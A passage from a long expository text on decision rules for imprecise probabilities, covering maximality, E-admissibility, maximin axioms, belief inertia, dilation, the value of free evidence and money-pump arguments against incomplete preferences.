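| Hurwicz | C if α < 0.25; A, B if α > 0.25 | R if α < 0.5; A, B if α > 0.5 |

R is E-admissible because it ties with A and B at p = 0.5. Maximality and E-admissibility now permit the same options. They always do when the agent can randomise over its options in any proportions and its credal set is closed and convex.

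To see why, suppose that an option d is not best under any distribution in the set, and imagine a game between two players. One player picks a distribution from the set. The other picks a randomisation over the options and wins the amount by which its expected value exceeds that of d. If the second player knows the distribution, they can win something, because some option beats d under it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, they can do just as well without knowing it. So some randomisation beats d under every distribution, and maximality rejects d. Conversely, no randomisation can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. Under the distribution where that option is best, every option in the randomisation is worth at most as much, so their average is too.

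The result depends on the credal set being convex. In the earlier example, where the set contains only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, a sure 6 is not best under either distribution, but no randomisation between A and B beats it under both. Maximality therefore permits the sure 6, while E-admissibility rules it out. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if a credal set is convex but not closed, pairwise comparisons can also fail to identify the options that are best under some distribution in the set.

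Troffaes takes the result as a reason to doubt that options like C are optimal, even when the agent cannot randomise. Bradley disagrees in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. He asks why an option that would be a bad choice from a larger set should count as a bad choice from a smaller one. He seems right about an agent that cannot randomise, since it cannot choose R and has to compare C with only A and B. But such agents may be rare, because anyone with a coin or a random number generator can usually randomise.

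An agent that follows the maximin rule has a further problem with R. It values R at 5, but once the second coin has landed, it holds either A or B. It values each of these at only 3, so it would then rather have C. A later section covers this kind of reversal, along with other problems about sequences of choices.

### What it means to permit several options

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility preserve indecision. If we add a bonus of 0.5 to A, all three rules still permit both the improved gamble and B. Maximin, maximax and Hurwicz's rule remove indecision by giving each option a single score. An agent that uses one of them is indifferent between A and B but prefers the improved gamble to B, so it behaves like an agent with complete preferences on the small-improvement test.

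Bradley describes two ways to understand the options that a rule permits. On a strong reading, the permitted options are all equally good. On a weaker reading, the rule only advises against the options it rejects. For example, a vegetarian who rules out every meat dish need not consider the remaining dishes equally good. Bradley suggests that there may be no satisfactory rule for imprecise probabilities on the strong reading.

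A condition that the economist Amartya Sen calls beta shows why. It requires that if two options are both permitted, and adding options makes one of them impermissible, then the other becomes impermissible too. Maximality violates this condition. It permits both A and B when they are the only options. If we add a third option, A plus a bonus of 1, it still permits B but no longer permits A. This would be odd if A and B were equally good, but Bradley thinks options can be good in different ways. In an example he borrows from Robert Sugden, the faster of two racing cars wins when they race alone, but the other is easier to manoeuvre and wins when there are more cars on the track.

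The two kinds of rule also respond differently when the agent's beliefs become more precise. Troffaes points out that under the rules that preserve indecision, a smaller credal set can only shorten the list of permitted options. Suppose the agent learns that p is at least 0.45. A is then worth at least 4.5, so maximality rejects C and still permits A and B. Maximin switches from C to A, which it had rejected.

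Bradley prefers maximality to E-admissibility. One consideration in its favour is that it satisfies a condition he calls union consistency, which says that an option the agent may choose from each of two menus should also be permissible when the menus are combined. E-admissibility violates this condition. It permits C when the only other option is A, because C is better than A when p is below 0.4, and when the only other option is B, because C is better than B when p is above 0.6. But it does not permit C when all three options are available.

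A defender of E-admissibility can accept this result, because the case for C over A depends on p being low, the case for C over B depends on p being high, and no distribution supports both. Union consistency is plausible if pairwise comparisons settle what the agent may choose, but the two rules differ on whether they do. The violation therefore does not seem to be an independent reason to prefer maximality.

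### Axioms for the maximin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published in 1989, identify the preferences that fit the maximin rule. They keep Anscombe and Aumann's framework and its order and continuity axioms, and add three others:

- **Certainty-independence:** the agent's preference between f and g does not change when we mix both with the same constant act in the same proportions.
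- **Monotonicity:** if f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, the agent weakly prefers f.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it considers any mixture of them at least as good as f.

The five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set M of distributions such that the agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if

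min Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ min Σ p(s) u(g(s)),

where each minimum is over the distributions p in M. If the agent is not indifferent between all acts, its preferences determine M uniquely.

The main departure from expected utility theory is that certainty-independence covers only mixtures with constant acts. The maximin agent values A and B at 3 each, so it is indifferent between them. If we mix each of them half and half with B, the agent is no longer indifferent, because the mixture of A and B is worth 5 and the mixture of B with itself is still worth 3. This violates full independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence ignores hedging, and mixing A with B is a hedge because one gamble pays when the other does not. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge. If we instead mix A and B half and half with a sure 4, both mixtures have a lower expectation of 3.5, and the agent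 remains indifferent.

To prove the theorem, Gilboa and Schmeidler first show that the agent considers each act exactly as good as some constant act, which gives every act a single value. Certainty-independence then implies that doubling an act's payoffs doubles its value, and that adding a fixed amount to every payoff adds that amount to its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a sum of acts is at least the sum of their values. These are essentially the conditions for coherent lower expectations, so an argument much like the proof of the envelope theorem produces the set of distributions. The value of a gamble to this agent is the highest price that Walley's agent would pay for it.

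An agent with complete preferences can therefore have a credal set, and someone who makes Ellsberg's choices might have no indecision. The theorem also does not show that the agent thinks in terms of several distributions, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from preferences. Ozdenoren and co-authors later gave axioms for the rule in Savage's framework.

### From unanimity to maximin

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) connects unanimity preference with the maximin rule by giving the agent two preference relations. The first contains the objectively rational preferences, which are those the agent can convince other people are right, and it may be incomplete. The second is complete and describes what the agent will choose. It is subjectively rational if other people cannot convince the agent that it is wrong.

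The justified preferences satisfy full independence, and the agent can compare any two constant acts. The preferences that guide choice satisfy completeness and certainty-independence. Two further conditions connect the relations:

- **Consistency:** if the agent can justify weakly preferring f to g, it also weakly prefers f when it chooses.
- **Caution:** if f is a constant act and the agent cannot justify weakly preferring g to f, it weakly prefers f when it chooses.

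Gilboa and colleagues prove that these axioms, together with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, hold exactly when one utility function and one closed, convex credal set represent both relations. The agent can justify weakly preferring f to g when f has at least as much expected utility as g under every distribution in the set. When it has to choose, it compares each option's lowest expected utility across the set.

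A is worth more than a sure 2.99 under every distribution, so the agent can justify preferring A, and by Consistency it takes A. A is worth less than a sure 3.01 when p = 0.3, so the agent cannot justify choosing A, and by Caution it takes the sure amount. Since its preferences are continuous, it must treat A as equal in value to a sure 3, which is A's lower expectation. The agent values every other gamble at its lower expectation for the same reason, and it compares two gambles by comparing these values.

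Uncertainty aversion is not among these axioms because it follows from Caution. Gilboa and colleagues can also drop certainty-independence if they strengthen Caution slightly, so that the agent strictly prefers the constant act. Their theorem therefore shows what an agent must add to justified but incomplete preferences to arrive at the maximin rule. It must mainly adopt a policy of choosing the certain option unless all its probabilities favor the uncertain one.

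### Is maximin too cautious?

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin, so its probabilities for heads range from 0 to 1. A gamble that pays 1,000 on heads and nothing on tails then has a lower expectation of 0, so under the maximin rule the agent would take a sure 0.01 over the gamble. This seems far too cautious. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that critics often find the rule unreasonable, and they trace the problem to Caution, which they call a much more demanding assumption than Consistency.

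If we replace Caution with uncertainty aversion and keep the other axioms, the agent still follows a maximin rule, but it may use a smaller set of distributions to choose than to justify its preferences. For example, it might accept that the evidence allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7, but choose as if p were between 0.45 and 0.55. A and B then have a lower expectation of 4.5, and the agent prefers both to C. If its choices also satisfy full independence, the smaller set contains only one distribution and the agent maximises expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues do not say how to select the smaller set. They note that even what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, generalises their model to an agent that considers several ways of completing its preferences.

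A different objection also applies when the set is small. Under maximin, an agent values A as if p were 0.3 and B as if p were 0.7, even though B would be worth 7 if p were 0.3. The agent picks C because they treat the coin as biased against whichever gamble they take. Troffaes notes that maximin is the best policy in a game against an opponent who chooses the distribution to minimise the agent's expected gain. An agent facing such an opponent has a good reason to take C, but this reason does not apply to an ordinary coin, which has the same bias whichever bet the agent makes.

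An agent can also arrive at C without assuming bad luck, by minimising the largest amount by which its choice could fall short of the best available expected value. If p turns out to be 0.3, A falls short by 4, because B was worth 7. B falls short by the same amount if p is 0.7. C is never more than 3 below the best. If the agent can randomise, the same rule leads to R, which is never more than 2 below the best.

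But this policy makes the agent's choices depend on the menu. If only A and C are available, taking A risks a shortfall of 1 and taking C risks a shortfall of 3, so the agent takes A. When we add B to the menu, it switches to C. Bradley compares this pattern to a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that there is no fish, and orders steak instead. Such a pattern violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option the agent may choose from a menu remain permissible when other options are removed.

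Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends such dependence on the menu. He argues that a rational agent with uncertain probabilities should aim for robust choices, which is different from avoiding options with unknown chances. What counts as robust depends on the alternatives, so he thinks an agent can legitimately violate standard consistency conditions. On his view, aversion to unknown chances emerges when we force the choices to be consistent, and he considers it only "semi-rational". Nehring's account seems to explain why someone might choose C better than maximin does, because B's presence changes how much the agent could lose by taking A.

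### Picking among permitted options

An agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility still needs a way to choose among the permitted options. In *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi proposes secondary criteria. The agent first removes options that no distribution recommends, which leaves the E-admissible ones. Where possible, it then keeps only those that leave its other E-admissible options open. If several remain, it may use a version of maximin and choose the one with the greatest security, which we can measure by an option's lower expectation.

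The order makes a difference. Suppose we replace B with a gamble E that pays 1 on heads and 9 on tails, so it is worth 9 − 8p. Of A, C and E, only A and E are E-admissible, and E is more secure than A because its lower expectation, 3.4, is higher. Levi's agent therefore takes E, while the maximin rule picks C.

Levi's procedure also violates contraction consistency. Removing A makes C E-admissible, because C is worth more than E when p is above 0.625. C is also more secure than E, so the agent switches from E to C even though it had not chosen A. Levi can reply that A matters even when the agent does not take it, because while A is available, C is not the best option under any distribution. This is a reasonable ground for rejecting C, but it is less convincing for an agent that cares enough about security to use it to break ties.

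Under Bewley's status quo rule, an agent keeps what it has unless all its probabilities favor an alternative, so it needs no secondary measure of value. If it starts with A, it does not exchange A for B or C. If it starts with D, it exchanges D for A but not for B, because D is better than B when p is above 0.525.

As a principle of rational choice, the rule is less convincing. It has the agent keep C when offered A and B, and keep A when offered B and C, even though its beliefs and values are the same in both cases. The starting point may be an accident, such as the default option on a form. Any real drawbacks of changing plans belong in the payoffs, where they would also count for a precise agent. The rule also gives no answer when nothing is clearly the status quo, such as when someone must accept one of two job offers before a deadline. It may still help keep a series of choices consistent,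 which matters for the later question of whether traders can exploit an undecided agent.

An agent can also choose arbitrarily, for example by taking the first permitted option it thinks of or by flipping a coin. In a single choice, this seems no worse than other methods, because the agent has already used everything it believes and values to reject the other options. Gilboa and colleagues describe someone who has no information about two opposite bets, shrugs, and treats them as equivalent because they are symmetric. This does not mean she believes the probability is exactly one half, since she might still refuse to trade either bet for a sure payment of half the prize.

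### Does indecision cause paralysis?

Jon Williamson argues that imprecise probabilities leave an agent unable to choose. If it cannot say whether heads or tails is the better bet on a coin of unknown bias, it has no basis for picking one, and he takes this as evidence that something is wrong with its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one of the reasons for using sets of probabilities was that they can represent such incomparable options. This answers the objection about belief, but an agent that has to act may still want to know what to do.

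An agent with finitely many options can always choose a permissible one, because at least one is maximal and at least one is E-admissible. The agent is stuck only if it refuses to act without a preference, and none of the rules require it to refuse. A precise agent that is indifferent between two options does not get stuck either. The precise agent knows that it loses nothing in expectation by taking either option, whereas an undecided agent may be giving something up whichever option it takes. The undecided agent therefore has a reason to regret its lack of information, but it can still choose.

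Adopting a precise probability may also just move the arbitrary step from choosing an option to choosing a probability. In Troffaes's example of six options, a precise agent takes the gamble that pays 4 on tails if its probability for heads is below 0.4, a safer gamble if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and a gamble that pays 4 on heads if it is higher. The evidence allows any probability from 0.28 to 0.7. An agent that picks a number from this range for no particular reason gets a definite answer, but its choice of option is as arbitrary as if it had picked the option directly. A precise probability does help the agent keep its separate choices consistent with each other.

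The more serious worry is that the rules sometimes permit too much. Bradley considers a coin about which the agent knows nothing. In an example based on his, the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads and a bet that pays 1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The bet on ten heads has the higher expected value if the probability of heads is above about 0.9989, so both maximality and E-admissibility permit it. A sensible person would reject it, presumably because they think such an extreme bias is unlikely, but a plain set of distributions cannot express that judgement.

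An agent could avoid this result by leaving extreme values out of its credal set, but it would then need a reason for choosing one cutoff over another. The wider the set, the more options these rules permit. With a well-studied coin, the set is narrow and the rules usually agree with expected utility theory. They give the least guidance when the evidence is poor, so the charge is most troubling for choices with vast and distant consequences.

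## What happens to a set of probabilities when evidence arrives?

An agent whose credal set leaves it undecided may be able to collect evidence before it acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. When the agent learns E, each distribution p gives a hypothesis H the new probability

p(H | E) = p(H and E) / p(E),

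and the updated distributions form the new set. The agent drops any distribution that gave E a probability of zero, because the formula is undefined for it.

Suppose an urn is either mostly black (90% black marbles) or mostly white (10% black marbles). An agent's probabilities that it is mostly black range from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent then draws a black marble, which is nine times as likely to come from a mostly black urn, so it multiplies the odds in each distribution by nine. Odds of 1 to 9 become even, and odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. The range is now about 0.5 to 0.99. If the agent puts the marble back each time and draws two more black ones, the range narrows to about 0.988 to 0.9998.

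### Belief inertia

The rule works badly if the agent starts with the whole range from 0 to 1. A distribution that gives a hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1 keeps that probability whatever the evidence. Leaving out 0 and 1 does not help, because for any odds after the draw, some distribution started with odds one ninth as large. The range therefore stays the same after this draw and any further ones. Levi discussed this problem, now known as belief inertia, in 1980.

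The same problem arises with the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent's credal set includes a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the chance being 0.3, and no number of tosses can change that. After a thousand heads in a row, the agent would still pay no more than 3 for a gamble that pays 10 on heads.

Walley is not troubled by belief inertia. He calls completely uninformative beliefs "rather trivial models" and does not expect an agent to learn from them, but he points out that nearly uninformative beliefs can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argues that the range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Both answers are hard to reconcile with Joyce's view that an agent's beliefs must cover everything its evidence allows, because an agent with no evidence would then need the full range and could never leave it. Clinton Castro and Casey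 Hart use belief inertia to argue against views like Joyce's.

An agent that avoids the full range from 0 to 1 still has to choose the endpoints of its range. If the agent with the urn had started with a lower probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, its lower probability after three black marbles would be about 0.88 instead of 0.988. The choice matters less as evidence accumulates, but it can matter a lot when evidence is scarce, which is when people most want to use imprecise probabilities.

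### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model lets an agent start with no opinion about the next observation and still learn. For a coin, each distribution in the set behaves as if the agent had already seen s tosses, a fraction t of which landed heads. All the distributions share the same s, but t can be anything between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, a distribution gives heads on the next toss a probability of

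(h + st)/(n + s).

The agent's range therefore runs from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s). If s is 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, and 7/12 to 9/12 after 7 heads in 10 tosses. A precise agent that starts by treating every bias as equally likely uses s = 2 and t = 1/2, which gives 8/12 after the same tosses. The range has width s/(n + s), which falls to about 0.02 after 100 tosses if s is 2.

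The model avoids inertia because none of its distributions puts all its probability on a single value of the coin's bias. Even a distribution that gives heads a very low probability shifts quickly. With s = 2 and t = 0.01, the probability of heads rises from 0.01 to 0.34 after a single head. This rapid shift reflects a strong assumption about how to learn, and the agent has to choose s without any evidence about the coin. If s is 1, the range after 7 heads in 10 tosses is 7/11 to 8/11.

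The same formula works for more than two kinds of outcome. In Elga's example, two of the first three objects from the stranger's bag are tubes of toothpaste, so with s = 2 the probability that the next object is toothpaste ranges from 2/5 to 4/5. Unlike the maximum-entropy answer, this range does not depend on how we sort the other things in the bag.

### Discarding distributions that predicted badly

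Another response to inertia is to change the updating rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal, inspired by work by Wilson and Cattaneo, to remove from the set any distribution that gave the evidence an extremely small probability. Nobody had worked out the details when the entry appeared.

Suppose the agent keeps a distribution only if it gave the evidence at least half as much probability as the distribution that gave it the most. A distribution that gives the mostly black urn a probability of h gives a black marble a probability of 0.1 + 0.8h. The highest probability any distribution in the set gives a black marble is 0.9, so the agent keeps only those for which h is at least 0.4375. After the agent updates these on a black marble, its probabilities for the mostly black urn range from 0.875 to 1, even though they initially ranged from 0 to 1.

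However, this version makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose the agent puts the black marble back and then draws a white one. The two draws together are equally likely from either urn, so they should cancel out, but the agent ends with a range from 0.4375 to 1. If it had drawn the white marble first, it would have ended with a range from 0 to 0.5625. The agent can avoid this dependence on order by testing its original distributions against all the evidence so far each time it draws a marble, so that a distribution it discarded earlier can return.

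### Dilation

Evidence can also widen an agent's range of probabilities whichever way an observation turns out. This is called dilation. In Walley's standard example, someone may have arranged two fair coin tosses to match or to differ. Before the agent sees the second toss, the probability that the first landed heads is exactly 1/2. If the agent then sees that the second landed heads, the probability is 1 if the tosses always match and 0 if they always differ, so the range is now 0 to 1. The same happens if the second toss landed tails.

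Roger White presented a more puzzling case in 2010. The agent's probabilities for a proposition X range from 0.1 to 0.9. (In White's version, the agent knows nothing about X.) Someone who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin so that the agent cannot tell which side is heads. He takes the statements "X" and "not X", writes the true one on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses the coin. The agent sees which statement lands on top.

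Let H be the proposition that the coin landed heads, and Y the proposition that the side marked "X" is on top. Y is true exactly when H and X are both true or both false. If a distribution gives X a probability of x, then

p(Y) = 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5,
p(H | Y) = 0.5x / 0.5 = x,
p(H | not Y) = 0.5(1 − x) / 0.5 = 1 − x.

The probability of heads is exactly 0.5 before the agent looks. Afterwards it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever side is on top. Discarding the distributions that predicted badly would not prevent this, because every distribution gave Y the same probability.

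### White's appeal to Reflection

White argues that dilation conflicts with the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to this principle, an agent's present probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it is to have each. In the coin example, the agent knows that its range for H will be 0.1 to 0.9 whatever it sees. White concludes that Reflection requires it to have that range already, which seems absurd for a coin it knows to be fair.

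One reply is that each distribution in the set satisfies Reflection, since the average of x and 1 − x is 0.5. The two possible ranges are numerically the same but come from different sets of distributions. The distribution with x = 0.9 gives H a probability of 0.9 after Y and 0.1 after its negation, while the distribution with x = 0.1 does the reverse. The agent's beliefs were also imprecise from the start, because its probability for H and Y together ran from 0.05 to 0.45. This reply is good if Reflection applies to the whole credal set. But the agent already knows the prices at which it will bet on H after learning whether Y is true, and those prices are the same in both cases.

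Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with Reflection leads to inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of the account must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept precise probabilities in White's case. Others look for a principle better suited to sets of probabilities. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proposes two principles about when an agent should defer to another set of beliefs, and proves that under one of these principles, agents with coherent imprecise beliefs defer to their better-informed selves.

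Joyce accepts the widening and denies that Y is irrelevant. If the agent knew that X was true, it could infer from seeing "X" on top that the coin had landed heads, and if it knew that X was false, it could infer tails. An agent that is unsure about X therefore has strong evidence about how the coin landed but doesn't know whether that evidence favors heads or tails. In the special case of a precise agent that gives X a probability of 0.5, the two effects cancel exactly.

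Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggest that the example seems strange because people have poor intuitions about learning that two propositions are either both true or both false. A precise agent that gives X a probability of 0.9 should also raise its probability for heads to 0.9 after seeing "X", even though this may not seem like evidence about a fair coin. This explains much of the surprise in White's case, but it does not obviously explain the surprise in Walley's, where the agent only sees how one toss landed.

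### Does dilation require dependence?

Evidence cannot dilate H if the two are independent under every distribution in the agent's set, because then no distribution changes its probability for H. Pedersen and Wheeler stress this point in *Demystifying Dilation*. They build on Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorem that if evidence dilates H, the two are negatively correlated under any distribution that gives the lowest updated probability for H, and positively correlated under any that gives the highest. In White's case, these are the distributions with x = 0.1 and x = 0.9. Pedersen and Wheeler also claimed to characterise dilation completely in terms of such correlations, but Nielsen and Stewart showed in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that the general claim is false.

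Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation proper if the credal set correctly represents what the agent knows about how the events are related, and improper if it does not. They consider Walley's case proper. In White's case, they agree with Joyce that H and Y are dependent, but suggest that the agent can still treat Y as irrelevant to H. With sets of probabilities, one event can be irrelevant to a second even though the second is relevant to the first. They offer this as a consistent model without insisting that it is the correct one.

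The model seems to have a serious drawback, because the agent can treat Y as irrelevant to H only by giving up its range for X. If a distribution keeps H at 0.5 whether the agent learns Y or its negation, the two ways Y can be true must be equally likely, and so must the two ways it can be false. X is true in exactly one case of each pair, so its probability must be 0.5.

Pedersen and Wheeler also use a betting game to defend keeping the probability at 0.5. A player repeatedly guesses how a fair coin landed, but wins or loses money only when that coin has matched a second coin of unknown bias. If he always guesses heads, an opponent who chooses a second coin with a 0.1 chance of heads wins an average of 0.8 per unit staked in the rounds where the coins match. If he guesses by tossing another fair coin, he breaks even on average whatever the bias. But the protection comes from the extra coin,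 and an agent whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9 could toss one too, so the game does not show that the probability should stay at 0.5.

Henry Kyburg avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but this conflicts with Bayes' rule. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine whether an agent could avoid dilation by changing the updating rule or by holding only credal sets that cannot dilate. They do not think dilation is a good reason to abandon the usual updating rule.

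### Paying to avoid free evidence

Suppose White's agent follows the maximin rule, and someone offers it a bet for 0.4 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before the agent looks at the coin, the bet has an expected gain of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under every distribution, so the agent accepts. After it learns Y, the expected gain ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, so the agent refuses and gets 0. It also refuses if it learns that Y is false.

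If the agent foresees this, it will assign a value of 0 to looking and 0.1 to not looking. It would pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the coin before it decides, even though the evidence is free and the agent could ignore it.

A precise agent never does this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, call the advice that follows Good's Principle: if an agent can learn something relevant for free, it should do so before making its final decision. The table shows why for a precise agent that gives X a probability of 0.9.

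| | After Y | After not Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the better option each time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Without the evidence, the agent has to choose one row and receives its average, which is at most 0.1. With the evidence, it can choose the better option in each column. In general, if E₁, E₂ and so on are the things the agent might learn, and V(a | Eₖ) is the expected value of option a after Eₖ, then

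Σ p(Eₖ) max V(a | Eₖ) ≥ max Σ p(Eₖ) V(a | Eₖ),

where each maximum is over the options. The best option overall is still available after every piece of evidence, so the agent can always do at least as well as if it had not looked.

The theorem assumes that learning does not change the payoffs. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone deciding whether to read a detective novel. A friend who offers to reveal the murderer is not offering free evidence in Good's sense, because the book is less enjoyable once you know the answer. In White's coin example, learning does not change the payoffs.

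### A partial rescue

Good's theorem applies to each distribution in the agent's set, yet looking at the coin has no expected benefit under any of them. Bradley and Steele explain why by imagining the distributions as members of a committee. The member with x = 0.9 wants to bet only after Y, and the member with x = 0.1 wants to bet only after not Y. Each would like to look if it could make the later choice alone. But the committee chooses by the maximin rule and will refuse the bet in both cases, so every member expects to gain nothing by looking.

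Under maximality, the agent may either take or refuse the bet after it looks, and it cannot predict which it will do. For the member with x = 0.9, looking would be worth 0.25 if the agent bets only after Y, 0.1 if it always bets, 0 if it never bets, and −0.15 if it bets only after not Y. Paying 0.01 to avoid looking is worth 0.09. Some of the possible values of looking are higher than 0.09 and others are lower, so the agent may look or pay not to.

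Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. After each piece of evidence, the option that is best under a given distribution is among those the agent may choose. An agent who looks might therefore always choose that option, and by Good's theorem, doing so is worth at least as much under that distribution as not looking. So no distribution can rule out looking. The same holds for E-admissibility. This is better than the maximin result, but the agent may still pay to remain ignorant, which matters for the later question of whether an AI system would have a motive to consult humans.

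Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better, because such a rule has to give up either completeness or independence. They borrow an argument from Seidenfeld to show what goes wrong if the rule gives up independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but would rather have a mixture of B and C than a mixture of A and C with the same probabilities. A random event determines whether the agent gets C or a choice between A and B. If it learns the result before it chooses, it will take A whenever it has a choice, so learning amounts to accepting the mixture of A and C. If it chooses without learning the result, it can have the mixture of B and C, which it prefers, so it will pay not to learn.

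### When can a maximin agent plan consistently?

The maximin agent could safely look at the coin if it could commit to taking the bet whatever it saw, because that plan is worth 0.1 under every distribution. But once it looks, it will want to abandon the plan. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified a condition on credal sets, called rectangularity, under which the agent does not want to abandon its plan.

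A credal set is rectangular if we can freely combine its parts. Take the probabilities that one distribution gives to the possible pieces of evidence. For each piece of evidence, take an updated distribution from any member of the set, using different members for different pieces if we like. The combination must also belong to the set. The lower expectation of a gamble f then satisfies

min E_p(f) = min Σ p(Eₖ) min E_q(f | Eₖ),

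where the outer minimum on each side is over p and the inner minimum is over q. The agent can therefore value a plan as a whole, or work backwards from what it would think after each piece of evidence, and get the same answer.

The set in White's example is not rectangular. It contains a distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.1 after Y and 0.9 after not Y, but none that gives heads 0.1 in both cases. For the bet at 0.4, the left side of the equation is 0.1 and the right side is −0.3. If we add the missing combinations, the probability of heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 before the agent looks. The agent then refuses the bet from the start and has no reason to avoid the evidence. White said Reflection would require this same range of 0.1 to 0.9, and it is just as hard to accept here, because the agent knows the coin is fair.

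Rectangularity also conflicts with the choices the maximin rule was supposed to explain. With Ellsberg's urn, a maximin agent prefers the bet on blue or yellow to the bet on red or yellow, because their lower expectations are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose the agent then learns whether the marble is yellow. If the marble is yellow, both bets win. If not, the lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent would want to switch to red or yellow. Making the set rectangular removes this reversal, but it lowers the value of the bet on blue or yellow to 0 and leaves the bet on red or yellow at 1/3, so the agent no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. Its probability for red also runs from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that a third of the marbles are red.

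Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent expects to learn. White's agent has a rectangular set if someone will tell it whether X is true, because learning this leaves the probability of heads at 0.5 under every distribution, but not if it will see the coin. To plan consistently in both situations, it would have to hold different beliefs about the same fair coin depending on what it was about to learn. A theorem by Epstein and Le Breton, which Bradley and Steele cite, suggests that this problem is general. It effectively shows that an agent with imprecise beliefs and complete preferences cannot always avoid being averse to information. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning covered later, keeps plans consistent by changing the updating rule instead of the initial set.

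## Can an agent that leaves some options uncompared be exploited?

An undecided agent can lose out over a series of choices even when it learns nothing along the way. Suppose again that a coin's probability of heads, p, is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Gamble A pays 10 on heads, and gamble B pays 10 on tails. Gamble A − 1 pays 1 less than A whichever way the coin lands. The agent prefers A to A − 1 but is undecided between A and B, and between A − 1 and B. It starts with A, and a trader offers it B in exchange. The agent accepts, since it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A − 1 in exchange for B, and the agent accepts again. Its preferences allowed both trades, which together cost it 1 for certain.

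A sequence of trades like this is a money pump, and theorists use money pumps to argue that the preferences that allow them are irrational. A precise agent could not lose this way. If it is willing to trade A for B, it considers B at least as good as A, so it prefers B to A − 1 and refuses the second trade.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts a pump as convincing only if the agent knows in advance every offer it will get, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. Even an agent that knows about both trades above may refuse either one, so its preferences permit the loss but don't force it. If it stops after the first, it holds B instead of A, and the trader may have gained nothing.

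Gustafsson argues that the agent should still refuse the first trade. Making both trades is irrational, because the agent ends up with A − 1 when it could have kept A. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational, at least one of the two trades must be. The second isn't, because A is no longer available by then and the agent doesn't prefer B to A − 1, so the first must be. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first trade is a mistake even if the agent then keeps B.

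An agent that takes this precaution avoids the simple pump but not a longer one. In the longer pump, the agent holds A and knows that it will get up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent would get for A | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| First | A − 1 | Accepts, because refusing risks A − 2 |
| Second | A − 2 | Accepts or refuses |
| Third | B | Accepts, because refusing risks B − 1 |
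| Fourth | B − 1 | Accepts or refuses |

The agent works backwards from the last offer, where it is undecided between A and B − 1 and might take either. If it refuses B at the third offer, it might end up with B − 1, which is worse than B, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to B. So it would accept B. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between A − 2 and B, and it is undecided between them. If it refuses the first offer, it might end up with A − 2, which is worse than A − 1, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to A − 1. So it accepts the first offer and pays 1 for a gamble it could have kept by refusing all four.

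This reasoning depends on an assumption that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still obtain from there, not on earlier trades. Without this assumption, the agent could reason at the fourth offer that, having already refused B, it should not settle for B − 1. Gustafsson replies that once B is gone, the agent's earlier chance to have it is no reason to prefer A to B − 1.

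He thinks a rational agent needs only a disposition to rank two options when it compares them. It need not have compared every pair already, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. His argument is aimed at agents that would still be undecided after making the comparison.

### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) raises a similar problem for agents with sets of probabilities. Someone offers the agent a bet on the coin and then, whatever the agent decides, a second bet on the same toss. The agent knows about both offers from the start and makes both decisions before the coin lands.

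| Bets accepted | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected value across the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | −10 | 15 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
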